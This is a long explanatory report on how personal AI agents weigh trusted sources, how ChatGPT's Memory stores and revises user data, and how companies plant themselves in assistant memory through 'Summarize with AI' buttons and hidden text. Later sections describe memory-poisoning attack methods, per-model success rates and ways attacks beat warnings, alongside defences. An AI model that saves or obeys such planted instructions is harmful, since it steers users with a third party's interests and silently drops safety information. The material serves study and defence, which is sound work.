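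odds of yes = 1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) = 9 × (0.4/0.6) = 6

The first fraction comes from the group, which says yes 90% of the time when the answer is yes and 10% of the time when it is no. The second comes from the reviewer, who says no 40% of the time when the answer is yes and 60% of the time when it is no. Odds of 6 to 1 mean a probability of 6/7, or 0.86. The group alone would have given 0.90, so the reviewer makes little difference.

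Each further reviewer who independently says no multiplies the odds by two thirds. After five reviewers say no, the odds are about 1.2 and the agent still leans towards yes, but a sixth lowers them to 0.8, and it should then lean towards no. An agent that reads only an allowed list of sources would never see the reviews, and one that follows a simple ranking of sources would side with the group however many reviewers disagreed.

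This result depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. If five of the six had copied the first, they would add no information and the probability would still be 0.86. Online reviews often repeat one another or the manufacturer's description, so an agent that only counts them will give them too much weight.

The starting odds matter too. Suppose one kettle in a hundred has a dangerous fault, and the group warns that Joan's has it. The odds rise from 1/99 to 9/99, a probability of about 8%. She may well stop using the kettle anyway, because a fire is much worse than the cost of a new one. But the agent shouldn't tell her that the fault is 90% likely just because the group is right 90% of the time.

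### Lowering trust after errors

Joan probably can't say whether her testing group is right 90% or 75% of the time, but her agent can estimate this by recording which of the group's claims turn out to be right. If the agent has checked ten of a source's claims and found eight right, the estimate is 8/10, or 0.80. After three more errors, it is 8/13, or 0.62. Under the same assumptions as before, a yes from this source would multiply the odds by 4 before those three errors and by 1.6 after them.

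Simple counting is unreliable for very short records. A source with one correct claim would score 1/1, and no amount of contrary evidence could outweigh it. A common remedy is to start every source with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which lowers that score to 2/3. With very long records, simple counting is slow to show a decline. A source with 800 correct claims and 200 errors would still score 0.80 after three more errors, even if a new owner had just dismissed all its testers. Giving recent claims more weight would lower the score faster.

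To check the testing group's claims, the agent also needs other evidence, such as a safety recall or Joan's own experience with the kettle. If it reads only the group's site, it will notice few errors beyond those the group admits. An allowed list therefore makes it harder to discover that a site no longer belongs on it.

In Google's feature, users have to revise their choices themselves by unticking a box. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources*, describes an October test of a button in the citations panel beside an AI answer that opens the user's list of sources. This placement is sensible because a reader who has just followed a citation to a bad article can remove the site immediately.

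### Models have favourites already

Joan's source rule also has to compete with preferences the model picked up in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models from six developers for such preferences. The researchers showed a model two news stories with the same content but different publishers' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They repeated this for many pairs of publishers and calculated how often the model chose each publisher. They ran similar tests with research papers and online shops.

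Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred some sources over others, and these models tended to favour the same sources. Some of these preferences were sensible. When choosing between papers on health, models picked the one labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time, compared with only 19% for papers on computer vision. So the models' preferences already depend to some extent on the subject, without anyone telling them to consider it.

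Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown its name, but 53% when shown its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such gaps by using deceptive identities. A list of web domains gives some protection, because a program can check an address exactly.

Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't reliably reveal its preferences. GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to larger followings when choosing between stories. Joan would learn more by giving her agent the same claim under two publishers' names and checking whether its answer changes.

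The researchers then used real news about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that pairs coverage from the left, centre and right. For each event, the model chose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the outlets' names changed their choices substantially. Swapping the names also shifted the choices, with right-leaning articles chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

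Instructions worked better when they told the model what to look for, though it did not always follow them. In a test with sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. When told to prioritise delivery time, it chose the fastest offer 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

Joan should therefore name the group she trusts and the subject her rule covers, because telling her agent to be unbiased will probably achieve little. It is uncertain how well a model would follow her rule. Khan and colleagues did not test an instruction to believe one named publisher over another, and their AllSides test asked models to choose an article, not to decide which of two contradictory claims was true. The 12 models they tested are much weaker than those in current agents, but the larger ones had stronger preferences,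 so there is no reason to expect that the problem has gone away.

An agent could rely less on the model's judgement by using separate code to weigh sources. The model would extract each source's claims, and the code would look up the sources' track records and use them to combine the claims. The model's bias towards famous names would then no longer set the weights, though it could still misread a claim or fail to notice that two sources share an origin. Khan and colleagues cite a related 2024 system by Hwang and colleagues, which estimates how reliable sources are and uses the estimates to guide a model's output.

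### The case for letting users choose

If Joan doesn't choose her sources, her agent will still favor some over others based on the model's preferences, which she didn't choose and can't easily see. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest that users may need ways to adjust or override these preferences.

Companies' own rankings are not neutral either. Amazon's BuyBox algorithm, which picks the default seller for a product, heavily favours items that Amazon sells or ships. The models in the study gave more weight to price and ratings. An agent that follows its user's criteria could therefore counteract a shop's preference for its own products.

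Henry (2026) argues in *Personal AI Manifesto* that people should stay in control of what they read because it shapes how they think. Under his proposal, each person would tell their AI which sources to trust and give it a personal "system of beliefs" to draw on in its answers.

Asking an agent to rely on sources Joan trusts is very different from asking it to answer from her existing beliefs. A testing group she trusts can surprise her by failing a kettle she likes, but an agent that answers from her beliefs may explain the bad result away. An agent can reasonably use her values to decide what matters in a choice, but her beliefs about facts should remain open to correction.

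### Shutting out correction

Even a list of sources can keep users from being corrected if they pick only sources that agree with them. Southern (2026) makes this objection to Google's feature in *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles*. A filter bubble forms when people see mainly what matches their earlier choices. Southern also points out that the feature rewards publishers readers already trust, while a new site has to become known before anyone can choose it. A new laboratory that ran better kettle tests than Joan's group would face this problem.

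There is little direct evidence about how Preferred Sources affects readers. Khan and colleagues cite research that connects the information people see with echo chambers, polarisation and susceptibility to misinformation, but those studies did not examine this feature. Google's click figures don't show whether readers who click twice as often on a favourite site are reading more news in total or have stopped reading something else.

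Outsiders have had little data on the effects of Google's Preferred Sources feature. Digiday reported that six months after the launch, publishers could not see how many people had chosen them or how much traffic resulted (*Without transparency, publishers can't tell if Google's Preferred Sources feature benefits them*). Google has since begun emailing site owners the number of people who selected their site (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Email Tells You How Many Preferred Source Subscribers*). That helps publishers, but researchers studying filter bubbles would need to know what else those people read.

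Google's reply, in *6 ways to get a more customized Search experience*, is that chosen sites appear "along with a range of sources". It has also added features that could bring in outside views. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced a "Highly Cited" label for articles that many others refer to, and a row of links to forums and social media for some searches. But a highly cited article may agree with all the sources on Joan's list, and a forum post that disagrees with them may be poorly argued.

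A personal agent could look for disagreement more deliberately. It would give Joan's trusted sources more weight but keep reading others, and tell her when outside evidence might change her decision. Suppose she wants to buy the kettle only if it is at least 75% likely to switch itself off. One dissenting reviewer lowers the probability from 90% to 86%, and a second lowers it to 80%, so the agent doesn't need to interrupt her. A third lowers it to 73%, which is below her threshold. The agent still estimates that the group is probably right, but it should now show her the three reviews and explain why they matter.

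One good source that disagrees can be enough to put a claim in doubt. If a safety regulator that is also right 90% of the time independently contradicts the testing group, the probability that the group is right falls to 0.50. Joan needs to hear about the disagreement even if the regulator isn't on any of her lists.

An agent that reads sources outside the list will come across more fake reviews and more pages with hidden instructions. A shop could also post invented complaints to make a rival's kettle look controversial. Giving unknown sources low weight limits the damage from false claims, provided that the agent doesn't count copies of the same claim as independent and that no company has secretly added itself to the agent's memory as a trusted source.

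A strict list still makes sense for a narrow task, such as searching the medical literature. For a standing rule like Joan's, the better default is to give the group extra weight while searching the rest of the web, so her agent can find out when the group is wrong.

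## How ChatGPT's memory records and revises what users say

Joan's agent has to remember her source rule for it to be of much use when she buys her next kettle. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has a feature called Memory that carries what users say into later conversations. OpenAI rebuilt Memory in June 2026. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, start with what Memory already holds about their user.

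OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists five sources that the feature can draw on, depending on the user's plan and region:

- Past chats
- Saved memories, which are short notes that ChatGPT keeps separately from the chats
- Custom instructions, where users write what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond
- Files in the user's ChatGPT library
- Content from connected apps, such as Gmail

Joan can create a saved memory by telling ChatGPT to remember that she trusts the testing group on household products. ChatGPT can also save a detail that seems useful without being asked, or use something from an old chat without saving it as a separate memory. If she once complained about fake shop reviews while asking about toasters, that complaint may shape an answer about kettles a year later. A connected inbox also gives ChatGPT access to what other people have written to her and about her.

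### What a user can see and delete

Joan can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, open a page called the memory summary, or check the list of sources that sometimes appears under a personalised answer. None of these is complete. The summary is high-level and may omit details, so ChatGPT may still have her phone number even if the summary doesn't show it. The list of sources may not include everything that shaped an answer.

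To correct a mistake, a user can type into the summary or tell ChatGPT that something is out of date. Removing information takes more work because each control covers only some of the places where the information may be stored.

| What Joan does | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often. | The original chat, file or email |
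| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that note. | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat disappears from her history. | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | ChatGPT deletes what the summary shows and stops using Memory. | Past chats, which can supply new memories if she turns Memory on again |
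| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT can no longer open the app. | Past chats that used the app's content |

Asking ChatGPT not to mention something is different from asking it to forget it. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of the June redesign, gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference. ChatGPT can follow that instruction only if it keeps a note about Stan. If a user deletes everything about him, the instruction is deleted too, and ChatGPT may mention Stan again the next time he sends an email.

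### From saved notes to "dreaming"

When OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The note didn't change after the trip, so it was wrong by August. The technology news site Thurrott quotes an explanation that saved memories could also contradict one another. For example, a note that someone was training for a marathon could remain alongside a conflicting later note.

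In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that goes through a user's chat history and writes notes without waiting for a request. At first it only supplemented the saved memories, but the version OpenAI released in June 2026 can work as a memory system by itself. It combines information from many conversations and revises it as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth, which allowed it to start offering them the new system.

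Revising notes automatically solves a real problem, but it makes the stored text less predictable. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they had treated saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change "really disruptive". Such a user would worry about entries like Joan's fare rule. If a background process shortened it to "prefers refundable tickets if the price is reasonable", the note would still be true but would omit the 15% limit.

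Users can switch back to the older list where that option is available. Custom instructions are probably a better place for an exact rule because they contain the user's own wording, as do the instruction files people write for other agents. Memory suits preferences that Joan mentions in passing and wouldn't think to write down.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the notes ChatGPT had saved about real users. The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. The participants used their right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to obtain copies of their ChatGPT data, then donated the copies to the researchers.

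The records show each time ChatGPT updated its saved memories, so the researchers could match every entry to the message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants. The conversations containing these entries had 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved something after about one message in eleven.

To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the preceding message for phrases such as "remember", "add to memory" and "forget". They found one in 84 messages, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries by itself.

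That figure shows how rarely people give an explicit command, but not how often they would object to an entry. If Joan writes "never share my phone number", she wants ChatGPT to keep the rule, but her message contains none of those phrases, so it would count towards the 96%. The search could also miss requests that aren't in English, and 30 of the 65 people with entries wrote mainly in another language.

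A larger study suggests that language doesn't explain the result. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed the donated histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for memory requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors, and still classified more than 95% of the memory entries as automatic.

### Personal details and states of mind

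Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the entries' contents. GPT-4o labeled 28% of the entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names and details of someone's economic or social identity, and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, most often about health. Thirty-five percent of participants had health information in their saved memories.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's stated policy of training ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. But OpenAI's current help page warns that sensitive information can appear in Memory if users share it. The percentages are also rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 74% of the time on average.

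GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries. Most of it is probably less intrusive than it sounds, since 73% of these entries described what the paper calls desires, which include ordinary preferences. A note that Joan likes refundable tickets would count, and her agent needs it. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries. One note recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, which an agent doesn't need to know to book a flight.

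Most entries were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's history and judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased what the user had said. Another 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because ChatGPT had taken the information from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Other low-rated entries did go beyond what the user had said. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the person may have been looking for music for someone else.

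The paper's best-known accuracy figure, that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, is less useful. It is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's conversations and earlier memories, so an entry can score highly and still misrepresent the user.

Misrepresentation matters more when it makes something temporary seem permanent. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses when it condensed conversations into memory. An agent that did the same with preferences might hear that Joan is too tired for a long flight this week and record that she avoids long flights.

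Both studies have limits. Participants in the smaller one were all regular users, most lived in Europe or the United States, and nearly three quarters were men. Both teams collected their data before the June redesign and counted only entries in ChatGPT's list of saved memories. Nobody has published a similar count for the notes that the new version of dreaming writes. The share that users explicitly request is probably even smaller now, since OpenAI designed dreaming to work without such requests.

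### How a new statement changes an old one

A memory system has to decide what each new statement does to the notes it already has. OpenAI doesn't explain how dreaming makes this decision, but a typical procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the statement. A model picks out something worth keeping and rewrites it so that it makes sense outside the conversation.
2. Find related entries. The program searches memory for notes on the same subject, usually by comparing their meanings.
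3. Choose a change. The model compares the new statement with those notes, then adds an entry, replaces one, deletes one or leaves everything alone.
4. Save the result, ideally with the date and the user's original words.

Suppose Joan had first told her agent, "never share my phone number", a stricter rule than the one she has now. A month later, while the agent is booking her a check-up, she says, "the dentist can have it".

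In the first step, the model has to work out that "it" means her phone number. It also has to decide whether "the dentist" means this practice or whichever dentist she is seeing at the time, which will matter if she changes dentists. In the second step, the program should find the original ban. If the search misses it, the program will add the new permission as an unrelated note, and the agent's later behavior will depend on which of the two notes it retrieves.

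If the program finds the ban, the model can read her remark in three ways:

| Reading | What memory contains afterwards | Dentist today | Same dentist next year | A shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Never share Joan's phone number, except with her dentist. | Send | Send | Refuse |
| Replacement | Joan's dentist may have her phone number. | Send | Send | No rule applies |
| One-off | Never share Joan's phone number. | Send | Refuse or ask | Refuse |

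All three readings give the same result today, so Joan won't notice a mistake until later. If the model wrongly treats her remark as a one-off, the agent will ask her an unnecessary question next year. If it wrongly treats the remark as replacing the ban, the agent may give her number to the next shop that asks.

A model could easily make this second mistake because replacement is often correct for facts. Joan can't be in Singapore and at home at the same time, so a new location should replace the old one. But a narrow permission that follows a broad ban usually leaves the rest of the ban in place, just as a "no dogs" sign still applies to other dogs after the owner lets in a guide dog. A system that always prefers the newest statement would therefore mishandle her phone rule, even though it would update her location correctly.

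The difference between an exception and a one-off depends on the type of data. Once the dentist has Joan's number, sending it again reveals nothing unless it has changed. But her location changes constantly. If she says her sister can see it, a one-off might cover an afternoon, while an exception would let her sister keep seeing it indefinitely. When data keeps changing, the agent should ask how long a permission lasts.

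The best default for the phone number is to record an exception. The program should keep the ban and the exception in one entry, so that a search can't return one without the other. It shouldn't extend the permission to other medical offices on its own, since one remark about a dentist is little evidence of how Joan feels about them. If she later approves a dermatologist and a pharmacy, the agent could ask whether she wants a broader rule. That might be how she arrived at her current rule, which allows only medical offices.

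Keeping the original ban also makes the exception easy to undo. If Joan withdraws her permission for the dentist, the program removes the exception and the ban applies again. If the program had replaced the ban with the permission, deleting the permission would leave no phone rule. An older version of the entry would help in that case, and OpenAI offers version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms.

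### Acting on preferences from long ago

Even an accurate, up-to-date note doesn't help if the model fails to apply it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, a test of whether models follow preferences stated earlier in a conversation. The user states a preference, discusses other subjects, and then asks a question whose obvious answer would violate the preference. The test contains 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 topics.

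Most of the ten models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten turns of unrelated conversation. The preference was still in the context window, but the models failed to connect it with the question. Reminding them to consider the user's earlier preferences helped considerably, which suggests that an agent should check for relevant rules before it acts.

PersonaMem, from *Know Me, Respond to Me* by Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), also tests how models handle preferences that change. It has more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 conversations each, in which a user's circumstances and tastes change. The model has to choose the response that best suits the user as they are now. Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, chose correctly about half the time. They were better at recalling what a user had said than at applying it to a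 new situation.

Both the models and the memory systems around them have improved since then. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system (Inbenta, *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users*, 2026) to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new version of dreaming (AESOP Academy, 2026). The test prompts require information from earlier chats. For example, a user might ask which flash works with "my photography setup" without naming the camera.

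Following a preference is harder than recalling a fact, so OpenAI tests the two separately. It checks whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals to someone who once said they were vegetarian. It also tests requests whose right answer changes over time, such as one for a takeaway after the user has returned from Singapore. OpenAI reports improvements in both areas.

Joan's remark about the dentist is harder to handle than either, because no calendar shows that she has changed her mind and the agent has to apply the old rule and the new permission together. The *HabitusMem* test of withdrawn preferences comes closer to this case. A test for personal agents should also include exceptions and check that a permission for one recipient doesn't change what the agent sends to others.

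ChatGPT's recall score of 82.8% means it missed about one fact in six. That error rate is tolerable for restaurant suggestions, where Joan can repeat that she doesn't eat meat, but too high for a ban on sharing data. She should also put that ban somewhere that doesn't depend on recall, such as a permission setting.

### When memory reaches an agent that acts

Errors in memory have greater consequences once an agent can act on them. A dot, OpenAI's agent, has its own computer and can use the apps that its user connects. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it "starts with context from ChatGPT memory" and then learns how its user likes to work. If ChatGPT has wrongly recorded that Joan avoids long flights, the chatbot may recommend a stopover that she can ignore, but her dot may spend the afternoon planning a trip around that stopover.

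Sharing memory saves Joan from teaching a new agent everything again, but she may have told ChatGPT things for one purpose that she wouldn't want a dot to use for another. Contextual integrity applies even though both products belong to the same company. For example, information about a mole that she shared in a private chat about health could be out of place in a dot that writes to hotels and colleagues for her.

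OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what a dot does, and a separate check that runs before the dot acts. Joan's ban on sharing her number belongs in Custom Rules as well as in memory. Users can also turn off memory sharing between ChatGPT and their dots, but Grantham-Philips (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that this doesn't automatically delete what a dot has already received.

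### Why deleted information can remain

Suppose Joan tells ChatGPT that a dermatologist is checking a mole, and ChatGPT saves a note about the appointment. Dreaming later infers from several chats that she needs to stay out of the sun. Her dot receives this inference and, while planning a holiday, emails a hotel to ask for a shaded room for medical reasons. Joan then deletes the note about the appointment.

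The inference may remain, because it is a separate piece of text that doesn't mention the mole. The original chat also remains unless she deletes it, so ChatGPT can still use it. The dot may have its own copy, and the hotel has the email. Lin and colleagues' warning about derived data applies here, as it did to ARIEL's ranked lists.

Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories may influence new ones. On average, 70% of the words in a memory appeared in the same conversation or in other memories from it. Including the user's earlier conversations and memories raised this to 84%. However, people also repeat themselves, which would produce the same pattern. If old memories do influence new ones, an error in one memory can carry over into later ones and remain there after the user deletes the original.

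A memory system could deal with this by recording which statements each inference came from. When Joan deleted the note about the mole, the program could find the inferences that depended on it and either delete them or work them out again from what was left. The list of sources under ChatGPT's answers gives users some of this information, but only for the answer they are looking at, and the list may be incomplete.

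For now, users have to do much of the tracing themselves. OpenAI advises them to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), library files and connected apps. Joan would also have to deal with her dot separately. OpenAI lets users request the deletion of personal data, although Grantham-Philips notes that their rights depend on where they live.

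These controls don't cover every copy. Joan can ask the hotel to delete the email, but her agent can't make the hotel comply. If she has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may also use her chats and remembered information for training. Deleting a chat doesn't change the weights of a model that has already been trained on it.

It is easier to keep sensitive information out of memory in the first place. Joan could ask about the mole in a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories unless she later saves it as a regular chat. She could also leave herself out of the question. Dash and colleagues built a tool that suggests such rewordings, for example changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test with 36 messages, the researchers judged that 87% to 91% of the reworded questions were still as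 useful, depending on the tool's version. Rewording works for general advice, but a dot can't book an appointment for someone without knowing who needs it.

Deleting a fact, such as the note about the mole, leaves Joan's agent with less information about her, but deleting a rule, such as never to share her phone number, may lead it to disclose more. Before deleting a rule, the program should therefore tell her what the agent would be allowed to do without it.

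## Companies that plant themselves as trusted sources in an assistant's memory

A user can add a trusted source to an assistant's memory with one sentence, and a company can do the same by getting that sentence into the user's chat. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had tried this, mostly through web buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The researchers called the technique AI Recommendation Poisoning.

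The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, as labeled, but it can also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source on some subject. If the assistant has a memory feature and follows that instruction, the memory remains after the chat ends and can affect the assistant's answers weeks later.

Microsoft demonstrated this with an invented website about productivity. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's screenshots. One shows the assistant starting to answer while the full request is still visible in the input box. Another shows a saved memory from 29 January 2026 that describes the website as the user's preferred source for productivity advice. Joan's own source rule would look much the same, since it also names a source and a subject.

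### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts to plant such entries. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Their links opened Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. In the most aggressive attempts, companies tried to save whole advertisements, including product features. Free tools generate the links, so a website owner needs little technical skill.

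Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier planted in an assistant's memory is hypothetical. The count of 50 requests is also hard to interpret because it leaves out links that never appeared in the email traffic and counts each request equally, however many people clicked it.

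Marketers also lack good evidence that the buttons work. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* (2026), the consultant Casey Markee finds no evidence that they directly get sites cited by AI systems at scale. On one food blog, readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a summary.

Markee defends buttons whose requests users can see and edit, comparing them to bookmarks, and objects to hidden instructions. But one example he accepts asks the assistant both to summarize a recipe and to associate the blog with expertise in seafood. Unlike a bookmark, that association can change the advice someone gets about fish next month. Before Microsoft's report, Search Engine Journal had complained that such links give no notice that they will write to a user's ChatGPT memory. A separate button labelled "Remember this site" would be fair, but adding the request to a summary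 button relies on the user not reading it, even if the text is visible.

### What one planted entry can do

Suppose the shop reviewer who contradicted Joan's testing group has such a button. When her agent weighed the group's yes (90% reliable) against the reviewer's no (60% reliable), the probability that her kettle switches itself off was 0.86. Joan then clicks the button, and her agent records the reviewer as 99% reliable. The same formula now gives

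odds of yes = 1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.01/0.99) = 0.09

That is a probability of 0.08. The agent has reversed its answer although neither source has published anything new. If a second laboratory as good as the testing group independently said yes, the probability would rise only to 0.45, and a third would raise it to 0.88.

An ordinary assistant stores the word "trusted", not a figure of 99%, and how much weight that word gets depends on the model. An agent that keeps track records of its sources could do further damage by checking the testing group's claims against the planted source. It would count each disagreement as an error by the group and gradually stop trusting the source Joan actually chose.

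Microsoft points out that many of the companies' websites have comment sections and forums, and that an assistant told to treat a site as authoritative may also trust unvetted comments there. Microsoft reports no test of this, but the risk applies equally to sources that users choose themselves. If Joan's testing group hosts a forum, a kettle maker could post there under a false name. Her rule should therefore cover only the group's own test results, and the agent should store that limit with the web address. The agent then has to tell an article from the comments below it, which is harder than comparing addresses.

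### Later measurements

Researchers have since measured how often text planted in documents and web pages, rather than buttons, reaches memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory about the user. The simplest attack put the false memory in a fake user review at the end of the document. When the models managed their own memory and the aim was to change how they answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saved the false memory and GPT-5.5 saved it 4% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro saved it 62% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 79%. After the researchers refined the wording by automated search, GPT-5.5 saved it 99.8% of the time and Sonnet 64%. False memories with commercial aims were among the easiest to plant.

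In later conversations on a related subject, the memory system retrieved the planted entry at least 90% of the time. The entry then influenced 42% to 85% of the conversations, depending on the model. On unrelated subjects, the system retrieved the entry at most 8% of the time. Joan would therefore seldom see any sign of a planted entry about kettles until she asked about kettles.

The attack also worked in 24 of 25 attempts on the live versions of both ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers chose those attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the products were vulnerable but doesn't show how often the attack would normally work.

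*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) compared planted preferences with ones the user had stated. Five models summarised a news article containing one visible line addressed to AI assistants. The line led some of them to note that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. The models then answered questions about 100 everyday decisions. In a separate condition, memory contained a preference for short, simple answers that the user had actually stated. The last two columns show how much more often answers left out something critical to the decision than in the same setup without the preference.

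| Model | Saved the planted wish for no warnings | Increase after planted line | Increase after stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 71 points | 47 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 77 points | 15 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 56% | 23 points | 17 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0 points | 7 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | −1 point | 10 points |

The planted line had a larger effect than the stated preference, but it also asked for more, so the difference doesn't show that models give strangers' instructions more weight than users'. Still, two of the models treated a stranger's line as the user's own wish every time. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain at a house with an attached garage, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide. When the planted line caused an omission like this, the answer almost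 never indicated that anything was missing.

Neither study planted a trusted source through a summary button, so the success rate of the attempts Microsoft found is still unknown. Planted text can backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) put an instruction favouring one brand of wireless earbuds into one of 40 documents that a model used to make a recommendation. GPT models recommended the brand 23 percentage points more often, but Claude Sonnet recommended it 18 points less often and Claude Opus 46 points less often. The experiment didn't involve memory, but it suggests that a company could harm a rival by planting clumsy praise for the rival's product. A user would then miss a good product because the model had noticed the manipulation.

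### Recording where an entry came from

An assistant could tell Joan's rule from the reviewer's if its memory recorded who supplied each entry and when. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) presents a memory system that records which program created each entry, the channel it came through, a trust score and a dated history of changes. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes adding a digital signature and an expiry date. The extra fields take up little space, but the software has to preserve them every time it rewrites a note.

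That is difficult when a background process combines notes from many chats, as ChatGPT's does. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) discusses provenance laundering, in which such a process rewrites outside text as if it were part of the user's history. "The page included a request to be remembered" might become "Joan prefers this site". The safest rule is to treat a combined note as if it all came from its least trusted source, although the assistant would then give less weight to some of Joan's genuine preferences.

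*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a program that labels each memory entry by the channel it came through and ignores any claims in the text about itself. This works for a web page or an email, but the summary button puts its request in the input box where Joan types, so a simple version of the program would label the request as hers. The assistant should treat any text that a link fills in as outside text until Joan confirms it.

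Labels also need enforcement. *Ask, Forget, Repair* cites research in which attackers could still exploit several small models that had readable labels in their memory, while a separate program that checked origins before each action withstood the attacks. Such a check suits purchases and messages better than advice. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* presents a design meant to stop untrusted entries from causing consequential actions by themselves, but describes biased answers as "mitigated, not eliminated". To prevent a biased answer such as a bad kettle recommendation, the code that weighs sources would have to give no extra weight to a source that only an outside text had called trustworthy.

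### Asking first, or blocking the save

An agent could ask Joan before it stores a new trusted source. Asking about every memory would be tiresome, but people rarely adopt a new trusted source, so this question would seldom interrupt her. It should show where the request came from, as in "A button on this shop's page asks me to trust the shop on kettles. Should I?" Joan couldn't tell that from "Save your preferred source?" A separate program should write the question, because a model that has just read the planted text might repeat its flattering description of the shop.

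One such research system, TMA-NM, asks the user once before taking a legitimate action based on uncorroborated outside content. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, its developers report no successful attacks across eight models and no loss of usefulness on legitimate tasks. The safeguard depends on users reading the question. The paper varied how careless its simulated users were but did not test real people, who may tire of approval requests.

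A stricter defence is to stop the model from saving anything while it is handling outside text. But Joan then couldn't read a laboratory's report and say "remember this group" in the same chat. She would have to open a settings page or start a new conversation. The block also has to cover any background process that reads the chat later, or the planted text will still get into memory.

Telling the model not to save memories from outside text is easier but less dependable. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 still saved 95% of the false memories when given a plain warning. An automatically refined warning cut this to 1%, but the rate rose to 15% once the attack was adapted. With Kimi-K2.6, the same adaptation raised the rate from 6% to 65%. Even with the warnings, the models saved what users directly asked them to.

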